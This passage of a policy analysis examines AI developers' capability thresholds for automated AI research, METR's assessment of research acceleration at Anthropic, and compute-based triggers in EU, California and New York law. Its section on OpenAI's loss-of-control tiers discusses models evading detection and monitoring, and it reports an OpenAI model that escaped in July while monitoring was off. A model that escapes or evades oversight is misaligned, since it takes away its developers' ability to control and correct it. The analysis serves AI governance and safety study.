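| OpenAI, High | The model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Results, measured in labour |
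| OpenAI, Critical, "leading indicator" | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Replacement (weakest link) |
| OpenAI, Critical, "lagging indicator" | A new model generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Results |
| Google, acceleration | AI has already made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Results |
| Google, automation | A model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities | Replacement (weakest link) |

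Replacement tests follow the weakest-link reading, because research staff choose questions, design experiments, write code, interpret results and decide which projects to drop, and a model that fails at any one of these can't replace them. A results test counts everything people and the model achieve together, regardless of the model's separate abilities. For example, people might supply good judgement while the model supplies fast programming.

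Tests based on results therefore suit uneven models better, but they measure a whole company, including its staff and chips, so the same model could put one developer over the threshold but not another.

OpenAI's High threshold is unusual because it measures labour rather than progress. A model can meet it without doing everything a human assistant does, as long as it is worth as much. But no company has given every researcher a human assistant for comparison, so OpenAI has to estimate when a model is worth as much as one.

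The leading indicator for Critical is even vaguer. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI describes it only as a "superhuman research-scientist agent". A model might design algorithms better than anyone and still be poor at recognising which of its results matter. OpenAI would have to decide whether such a model fits the description.

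### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in version 2.1 of its policy, in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level research. The higher one was the ability to dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic returned to a single threshold in version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, and revised the test for it five weeks later.

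For the second route, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) required progress at double the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. It also required that automation had plausibly caused much of the doubling, so that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration".

Version 3.4, of July 2026, is stricter on both points. Progress must now also be double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. The trend must also seem *likely* to lead to greater acceleration.

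Suppose progress used to run at 10 points a year on some scale, and without AI it would by now have slowed to 5 because the easy improvements are used up. With AI, it stays at 10. That is twice the rate without AI, which satisfies the comparison in version 3.1, but it is no faster than before, so it fails the new comparison in version 3.4.

This case was Anthropic's main reason for the change. The company argues that if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, there may be good reason to expect steady progress rather than acceleration. It wants the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster, but admits that this has been hard to turn into a test.

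The argument works for a threshold about speed, but the safeguards attached to the threshold address more than speed. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or models. This monitoring becomes important once models do much of the research, even if overall progress is steady. In the invented example, half of all progress already depends on AI, yet the threshold would not trigger any of these measures. The slowdown could also end. If new data centres brought the pace without AI back to 10 and AI still doubled it, progress would jump to 20.

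### Amdahl's law

A model can be superhuman at most of a researcher's work and still fail to double the pace of research. The reason is a formula from computer engineering called Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as the remaining part allows. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

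speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a model does 60 days of the work in a 100-day project a hundred times faster, those 60 days shrink to 0.6. The other 40 remain, so the project takes 40.6 days, a speed-up of about 2.5 times. Even if the model did its share instantly, the project would still take 40 days.

| Share of the work that speeds up | How much faster that share becomes | Overall speed-up |
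|---|---|---|
| 50% | Instant | 2 times |
| 60% | 100 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 9.2 times |
| 95% | 100 times | 17 times |

Under this formula, AI must speed up at least half of the work to double a developer's pace, and at least 80% to reach OpenAI's fivefold figure. The last row shows a danger of replacement tests, since a model that can't do the remaining 5% of the work can't replace the research staff, even though research already runs 17 times as fast.

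Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions, but in practice people do more of the tasks that have become faster. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined this using Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that coding used to take half of their time. If extra code were useless without a matching amount of other work, even instant coding could only have doubled their code output. Their output rose eightfold, so the other work can't have limited them that strictly.

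Kwa estimated how much more research the eightfold increase in code represents using a standard economic formula, in which a researcher's output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. The estimate hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers must be coding 23 times as fast but spending only 17% of their time on it, and their output is 2.75 times as high. If it is a very good substitute, they code about four times as fast and do almost nothing else, and their output is 3.1 times as high.

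The estimate is less robust to doubts about the code itself. Code written with AI tends to be longer, and in an earlier METR experiment it was 1.2 to 2.6 times as long. Kwa gets a gain of only 1.8 to 2.1 after correcting for a middle value in that range and allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code the most. Staff may also write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as code for a diagram of a project's dependencies. Kwa's best guess is a gain of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

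### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling the work

Anthropic warns in a footnote to its threshold that progress may not double even if AI doubles what each researcher produces. In its example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, so effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

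If computing power still only triples in a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to make up the rest. At a rate of tripling each year, that gain takes three years, so researchers would need to fit three years of work on algorithms into one.

Researchers need chips as well as time to improve algorithms, because they have to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Under that assumption, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress without more chips takes nine times as much labour, because labour has to grow by the square of the increase in pace. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to double the pace of overall progress, and perhaps ten times as fast after several months, as good ideas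 become harder to find.

Kwa's estimate is much lower, at about 3.5 times. Kwa uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt that accounts for limited computing power only once, while Cotra accounts for it twice, in experiments and in the final training of models. Under that formula, a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output makes research about 1.8 times as fast.

On either estimate, Anthropic's researchers could become three times as productive without the company reaching its threshold. Kwa also notes that growth in computing power does not count towards the doubling. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would be about five times as fast when AI's own contribution reached a factor of two. Dangerous abilities would arrive sooner whether computing power or automation caused the speedup.

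### Surveys, task lengths and research judgement

Anthropic's staff report that their productivity is rising fast. In a 2025 survey by Anthropic, they said they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. By March 2026, the median respondent in a poll of research staff reported about four times as much output. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that 130 people were polled and that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. By the autumn, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting a twelvefold gain.

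People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's early 2025 experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes part of this error to inexperience with AI, which no longer applies to Anthropic's staff. Even so, self-reports are better evidence that the speedup is growing than of how large it is.

METR also measures models directly by estimating their "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length doubled every seven months in the original estimate, but about every three and a half months among models from 2024 and 2025. That raises yearly growth from about 3.3 times to about 10 times.

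A time horizon depends heavily on the success rate that testers require. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes at 80%. A researcher who delegates a day's work to such a model therefore still has to check whether it succeeded, and that checking doesn't automatically get faster when the model does the work.

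Judgement seems to be another such part. In Epoch AI's November tests, models doing research tasks reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. Anthropic had found something similar in April when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, and described the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment" and well short of a doubling.

These weaknesses are strong evidence that models couldn't yet replace a research team, but much weaker evidence about the pace of research, because the people at Anthropic can supply the judgement themselves. By Amdahl's law, doing so limits the pace only to the extent that it takes up their time.

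### From "well short" to "met"

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, so the risk from automated research was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company based this finding mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the model had saturated most of the relevant tests. METR (2026) considered the conclusion inadequately supported, partly because AI could greatly accelerate research before it fully automated anyone's job.

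By August, Anthropic was also telling the public about the pace of its research, which it said AI had made significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to an article on Webull, the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate.

The version of the report that Anthropic showed to METR was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 for one indicator from the figures in the private version. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

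The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any such measurement, but a developer that treats 2 as a strict limit would count the threshold as met at 2 and not at 1.97. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

METR reviewed the August report as part of a broader 11-week study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. As Lorica summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively estimated that AI caused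 about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

The result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The finding also applies mainly to tasks with clear answers, which are the tasks that uneven models do best. If models are improving twice as fast as before at programming puzzles but no faster at choosing research directions, an index made up mostly of puzzles will overstate their overall progress.

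The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by the old rate of progress. In Mowshowitz's view, the unreleased models rule this out and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This matters for Anthropic's threshold because a single jump gives little reason to expect more acceleration.

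METR and Anthropic had additional evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The company said it did this to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders can therefore read METR's conclusion but can't check most of the reasoning behind it.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. METR's central figures do not quite support this on a strict reading of version 3.4. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the original, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Anthropic's pace would meet the threshold when compared with its own past, but not when compared with what it would have been without AI.

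Anthropic may not have intended that strict reading. If progress has to be double what it would have been without AI, AI is responsible for the whole doubling, and Anthropic had no need to add that automation must plausibly be responsible for much of it. The company presumably wanted a looser test that compares progress with the old trend and lets other causes contribute. On that reading, Cotra's conclusion fits METR's central estimate.

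### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's policy covers a doubling that the company will "observe or expect", so Anthropic could avoid settling what had already happened. Including expected doublings addresses a weakness of results tests, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time benchmark scores show it. Zinner compared successive versions of Anthropic's filing and found that in the first, from 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, Anthropic added that this had already happened.

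A forecast can trigger safeguards earlier, but it gives outsiders less to check. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't name the models behind the forecast or give a size or date for the expected acceleration. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not publish them.

The results route also fits poorly with the rest of the policy, where some obligations depend on individual models. For example, outside review of a Risk Report is automatically required only if a model has crossed this threshold. But when the company's pace meets the threshold, it's unclear which model has crossed it. Anthropic judged on 9 November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. The company could therefore argue that it has met the threshold but has no model that requires a review. It let METR review its August report anyway, so the gap has not mattered yet.

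Anthropic's strongest promise to slow down has a similar problem. If Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The word "imminently" lets Anthropic act on forecasts, but clear evidence about competitors' unreleased models is hard to get.

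For now, meeting the threshold mainly commits Anthropic to work it had already planned, including the logging, ambitious security projects, systematic tests of how its models behave, and public progress reports. Zinner notes that the company was still "evaluating the implications" when it filed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's steps at the end of November as voluntary.

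### Too late, or only afterwards

Critics argue that both kinds of test come too late. AI can transform research long before it can do all the work needed to meet a replacement test, as the 95% example illustrates. Results tests usually detect an acceleration only after it has begun.

The LessWrong critique applies both objections to OpenAI's Critical threshold, the point at which the company has promised to halt development. It rejects the leading indicator because a model that meets it already does research better than the best people. It argues that the lagging indicator would be met only after about three years' worth of progress at the normal pace, assuming that "several months" means six months and that the pace jumps straight from normal to fivefold.

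On those assumptions, the critique's figure is slightly too high. Six months at five times the normal pace is two and a half years of progress, two years more than would have happened anyway. But the figure is probably too low for a realistic case, because the assumption of a sudden jump is generous to OpenAI. If the pace instead rose evenly from normal to fivefold over a year, that year would contain three years of progress, and the six months at full speed would bring the total to five and a half years.

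The delay can also be measured in model generations. OpenAI gives the example of the step from o1 to o3, sped up to four weeks. At that rate, OpenAI could build about six new generations in six months before it had to stop. At Anthropic's doubled pace, six months would bring a year of progress.

The critique also argues that nobody can measure the lagging indicator, since OpenAI defines neither a "generational" improvement nor "several months". It cites an Epoch AI estimate of how quickly training algorithms become more efficient, in which the upper end of the plausible range is about three times the lower end. This measurement problem is serious, but it is worse for Anthropic, because a threefold uncertainty could easily hide a doubling in the pace of progress but not a fivefold acceleration. A lower threshold gives an earlier but less certain warning, so a developer that chooses one also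 has to decide what to do when the measurement is inconclusive.

No one outside OpenAI checks the result, either. According to the critique, the GPT-5.5 system card lists outside evaluators for biology, cyberattack and sandbagging but none for self-improvement. METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outside evaluation of research speed is possible, even if the public sees little of the evidence. OpenAI may also lower its required safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without similar protection. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

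The developers have partly anticipated these objections. OpenAI labels its two conditions "leading" and "lagging", and either one triggers the halt, so a superhuman researcher would trigger it before any acceleration appeared in the results. OpenAI also intends its High threshold to apply well before either condition is met. Anthropic relies on forecasts for the same purpose, and concedes that it "may be sensible" to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards.

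However, OpenAI's leading indicator gives little protection against an uneven model, because such a model may greatly speed up research without becoming a superhuman research scientist. That leaves the lagging indicator, which requires a fivefold acceleration. If OpenAI's research ran at four times its 2024 pace for a year, the company would make four years' worth of progress without reaching the Critical threshold.

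## Laws that use compute, generality and risk tiers as triggers

Before any capability threshold can apply, lawmakers must decide which developers have to test for dangerous abilities. The EU, California and New York based this decision mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, and on how general the model is. The two states also consider how much the developer earns.

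### What brings a model under each law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including assessing and reducing that risk. A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations meets this test.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, which can be before training starts. The provider may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but must supply the evidence. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it cannot cite safeguards in this argument, because a model with safeguards still poses the risks that its provider has to manage. The Commission can also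 designate a general-purpose model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. All developers above the threshold must publish basic facts about their models and report serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and only they face the law's penalties.

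New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments signed in March 2026 brought the act close to California's law. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same compute and revenue figures and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

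| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ operations (a presumption) | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Generality | Competent at a wide range of distinct tasks | Broad training data, general output, adaptable to many tasks | Same as California |
| Company size | No minimum | Over $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Same as California |
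| Way in below the compute line | The Commission can designate a general-purpose model | None | None |
| Dates | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In the EU, providers of models placed on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU's compute threshold but below those of both states.

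### What a compute trigger assumes

Recital 111 of the Act describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for a model's capabilities and says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of generality, capabilities and the associated risk. A threshold can meet that standard only if dangerous abilities rise along with general capability, but models' scores on different tests rise together only loosely, as described earlier. The European Commission's guidelines call compute an "imperfect proxy".

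An imperfect proxy such as compute may be good enough, because the trigger decides only who has to investigate. If it catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary assessment. A developer can also estimate compute before training, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider how early and easily developers can tell whether the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Compute does well on these criteria, unlike most tests of dangerous abilities.

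The more serious error is to miss a dangerous model, because the developer may then have no duty to look for the danger. This can happen when a developer gives a model more compute after training, since all three laws count only the compute used to make it. In the simulated network attack described earlier, models did markedly better when they had more compute to run on. A model just below the legal threshold could therefore outperform one just above it.

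The EU's definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the standard rises over time, and the Commission confirms that it is not a fixed level. A provider might eventually show that its model is no longer among the most advanced, even though the model is as dangerous as before. The definition also doesn't specify whether a model qualifies if it matches the most advanced models in one ability, such as finding software flaws, but trails them in everything else.

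### A small model for biological design

Specialised models are the clearest test of these triggers. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per letter, its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fifth of the EU's threshold and 2% of California's. As a precaution, its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants, but none of the three laws would require this of a similar model today.

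More compute would not bring a narrow model under these laws, because it would still fail the generality test. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language, or images or video from text. This is only a guide, and a model that can do only a narrow set of tasks doesn't count. For example, under the guidelines, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations to simulate weather or physical systems is outside the rules. A model that only designs DNA or proteins would presumably be outside them too.

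The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so that power doesn't solve this. The California and New York laws likewise cover only models that are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model that designed dangerous proteins better than any specialist, and did nothing else, could therefore fall outside all three laws even if its training took 10²⁷ operations.

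Such a model would mainly help a team that lacked only the design. A general-purpose model could also operate that model and supply the skills it lacks, much like the two complementary models in the earlier five-step example.

The laws partly cover this last case through the general-purpose model. California's law excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software only if the model did not materially contribute. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, lists access to other AI models as a possible source of risk. It also calls for testing a model with the tools that people are likely to connect to it. But if the general-purpose model is below the compute threshold, these provisions usually don't apply, and nobody has to examine the pair.

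The United States briefly had a separate compute threshold for biological models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of about 22. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature partly acknowledged the remaining gap in SB 53, writing that smaller companies' foundation models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. That finding doesn't mention specialised models, which fall outside the law's definition of a foundation model.

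### Risk tiers in the EU Code

Under the EU Code, the developer of a covered general-purpose model must define risk tiers, which work much like capability thresholds. The Code names four risks that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer must set measurable tiers defined in terms of capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when a future model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. It must also leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability. But the developer chooses where to put the tiers and how much risk to accept.

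The Code gives developers many factors they can use to describe an uneven model. An appendix lists 14 capabilities, such as long-term planning and evading oversight; 10 tendencies, such as unreliable performance; and 13 conditions of use, such as the tools a model has and how closely people supervise it. The glossary defines a source of risk as a factor that might create the risk "alone or in combination with other factors".

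A developer could therefore write a tier for a model that is excellent at finding software flaws, moderately autonomous and connected to a good intrusion tool, but it doesn't have to. Signatories must analyse the pathways to harm, and that analysis should cover such combinations. Tiers need only refer to capabilities, however, so a combination that the analysis identifies as dangerous might have no tier of its own.

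The Code lets a developer skip some outside testing if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. This rule handles unevenness well because the new model must score no higher than the old one on *all* the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview was looser, because it relied on overall capability. Under the Code's rule, a developer in that position would have to show that the new model's gains on individual weapons tests are too minor to materially increase the risk.

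Another exemption is worded less carefully. Developers don't have to follow the Code's security measures for a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of some model with public weights. The Code doesn't specify whether the model must be inferior in every dangerous ability or only overall. If it only has to be inferior overall, a developer could leave a model poorly protected even though it was far better at cyberattacks than any model thieves could already download.

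### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is both the company's safety framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI mostly reuses the High and Critical thresholds from its Preparedness Framework as Tiers 2 and 3, but the tiers combine abilities in different ways.

| Risk | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Every ability or one? |
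|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Gives small organisations substantial help by removing bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks or the discovery and use of flaws | Finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened systems, OR carries out new attack strategies | One route is enough |
| Weapons | Enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a new threat, OR completes the full cycle of making a biological one | One route is enough at Tier 3; at Tier 2 the novice must be able to finish |
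| Harmful manipulation | None given | None given | Not applicable |
| Loss of control | Has the impact of a human expert on complex tasks; reliably evades detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods; evades monitoring | Apparently every one |

The cyber row keeps the wording that caused the disputes over Astra and the Hugging Face breach. It also adds the phrase "small organizations" to Tier 2, so a model that removed a bottleneck only for a large state hacking team might stay below the tier. The examples OpenAI gives beside each tier can be stricter than the tier itself. Tier 2's definition joins its alternatives with "or", but its example joins several abilities with "and", including technical novelty and consistent operations. If an assessor treated the example as a checklist, an uneven model would be much less likely to qualify. The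 example is more flexible on stealth, since it allows either long, stealthy campaigns or short, aggressive ones.

The weapons tiers cover only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI says that it can't fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting and is still researching how to assess nuclear and radiological risks.

The loss-of-control tiers, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory, allow for some unevenness. A model at Tier 2 "may still have relative strengths and weaknesses" compared with a human expert. But the definition describes reliable evasion of detection in a separate sentence, with no "or", so a model apparently needs both expert-level impact and stealth. Requiring several abilities makes sense for a model acting alone, but such a model needs stealth only if someone is watching. Monitoring was not running on the OpenAI model that escaped in July, so a model that was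 unable to hide could have escaped too.

OpenAI gives no tiers for manipulation, arguing that monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. The EU Code lets developers use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, except for four named risks, which include manipulation. The full framework that OpenAI must give the EU's AI Office may contain tiers missing from the public summary. Other developers have published tiers for manipulation. Microsoft's February 2026 framework, for example, includes harmful manipulation in its appendix of capability thresholds.

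### Enforcing a developer's own threshold

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its capability thresholds, but the law doesn't set those thresholds. A developer can therefore violate the law by failing to keep commitments it wrote itself.

If California and OpenAI disagreed about whether a model had reached Tier 3, only the state's Attorney General could sue for the penalty, and a court would have to decide what words such as "hardened" and "many" mean. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could protect OpenAI if it wrongly announced that it had complied, but it doesn't excuse a failure to follow the framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. Lawmakers had reduced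 it from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

New York's Attorney General will have similar powers from January. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also make rules. The law calls for developers to describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds, so the office could press a company to clarify vague wording before any dispute reaches court.

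In the EU, the Commission interprets the rules first. A developer that departs from its own framework isn't automatically liable, because fines are for intentional or negligent breaches of the Act. But under Article 101, the Commission considers commitments made under the Code when it sets a fine, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand access to a model, require safeguards or have the model withdrawn. According to *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it prefers to begin with technical talks.

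Both SB 53 and the EU Code call for interpretation in line with their purpose, which favours a reading that protects the public. Those instructions don't extend to a company's own framework. Because a vague promise is harder to break, a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to keep its framework vague.

The Attorney General would have difficulty using OpenAI's framework to enforce two of the company's more cautious positions. The framework reports that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, but it does not commit the company to doing so again. It also omits the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development at the Critical level. It says only that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and may approve further development if the risk is acceptable. OpenAI can also change the tiers without the state's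 approval, though California requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

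## Proposals for replacing or repairing capability thresholds

Under laws in Europe, California and New York, developers still choose their own capability thresholds. Critics have proposed changing what these thresholds measure, what happens when a model reaches one, or who decides whether it has.

### Limits on risk

A risk threshold is the highest probability of a given harm that a developer or regulator will accept. Aviation regulators, for example, limit the probability of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight. An AI developer could estimate the chance that its model contributes to a disaster, and add safeguards or withhold the model if that chance exceeds the threshold.

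In principle this suits uneven models, because the estimate covers the whole project and everyone involved in it. In the five-step example, a competent person succeeded 5.2% of the time alone, 52% of the time with the uneven model and 25% with the smooth one. Suppose a developer accepts an added risk of at most 2% a year. (The limit and the frequencies in the table are invented.)

| How often such a person tries | Added risk per year from the uneven model | Added risk per year from the smooth model |
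|---|---|---|
| Every 5 years | 9.5% | 3.9% |
| Every 20 years | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Every 100 years | 0.5% | 0.2% |

With one attempt every 20 years, only the uneven model is over the limit. The developer can also account for its safeguards. If they stopped nine out of ten attackers from getting help, the uneven model's added risk would fall from 2.4% to about 0.24%.

But whether a model exceeds the limit depends on how often people try, which can't be measured by testing the model. Both models exceed it if there is an attempt every five years, and neither does if there is one a century. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that AI developers lack the historical data that aviation regulators have, and that AI may fail in ways nobody has seen. Someone also has to choose the limit, which is partly a moral decision.

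In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. This is more practical than deciding directly by risk thresholds, but it brings back the original problem, because an even capability profile and an uneven one can carry the same risk, and no single level of ability describes both. Anterola and colleagues' method, which multiplies the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm, avoids that problem but requires estimates of all three, which are uncertain.

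### Starting from the outcome

An outcome-based threshold starts from the disasters a developer wants to prevent. The developer writes threat scenarios describing how someone could use a model to cause them, and testers check whether the model could "uniquely enable" any of the scenarios.

Meta took this approach in its framework of February 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says that Meta looks for capabilities that are essential to a scenario, such as "PhD level proficiency in biology". Meta then rates the model Moderate, High or Critical, depending on how it could contribute to the scenario in its planned form of release. Publishing the weights can therefore lead to a higher rating than offering the same model through a controlled service. This makes sense for uneven models, because anyone with the weights can work on the model's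 weaknesses.

A good scenario also specifies what the attacker can already do. A model that is excellent at designing pathogens but gives poor laboratory advice might enable an attack by trained technicians but not one by novices. Capability labels such as "PhD-level proficiency" are less helpful, because assessors can't easily decide whether they apply to a model that gives better advice than most specialists on designing sequences but worse advice than a student on growing cells.

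Meta counts only "net new" outcomes, which people could not already achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. The Forum warns that such comparisons can lead to "risk creep", in which small increases in risk gradually add up. Comparing against a fixed baseline year would reveal this build-up.

Comparing a model with its competitors can also reveal a danger. In the earlier example, two complementary models finished the project 0.5% and 2.9% of the time alone, but 59% of the time together. If the better one is already on the market, releasing the other raises an attacker's chance of success from 2.9% to 59%, which is clearly a new outcome. Assessors will see this only if they assume the attacker can use both models. They could also miss it by reading "uniquely enable" too literally, since neither model enables the attack by itself.

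### A threshold for the scarce step

A developer could instead set a separate threshold for the bottleneck in each scenario. Anthropic's current threshold for novel weapons comes closest to this, although it also requires that the team be able to finish the project. A model that could replace the scarce specialists would cross a threshold based only on the bottleneck, even if it was poor at the other steps.

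The five-step example shows when such a threshold works. Alone, the person had a 10% chance of completing the third step and a 5.2% chance of completing all five. If a model performed every other step perfectly but gave no help with the third, the person would succeed 10% of the time. A developer monitoring only the third step would therefore miss at most a doubling of the person's chance of success, while a model that is strong at that step increases it tenfold.

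A bottleneck threshold works badly when no step is much harder than the others. The team in the earlier weapons example had a 60% chance at each of four steps, and succeeded 13% of the time. A model that did one step perfectly would raise this to 22%, but a model that raised the chance at every step to 75% would raise it to 32%. Thresholds for single steps could catch the first model and miss the second, which is more dangerous but not outstanding at any one step.

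Bottlenecks also differ between attackers and change over time. Covering four scenarios and three kinds of attacker could require a dozen thresholds, and the developer would have to revise them whenever a new tool made a scarce skill common. A detailed public list might also show attackers where to concentrate their efforts. Anthropic plans to share its most worrying weapons pathways with policymakers, and developers could share detailed thresholds the same way, but the public would then be unable to check them.

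### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 because the old design had not worked as it had hoped. The company had expected that when a model crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities, it would apply its own safeguards and use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act.

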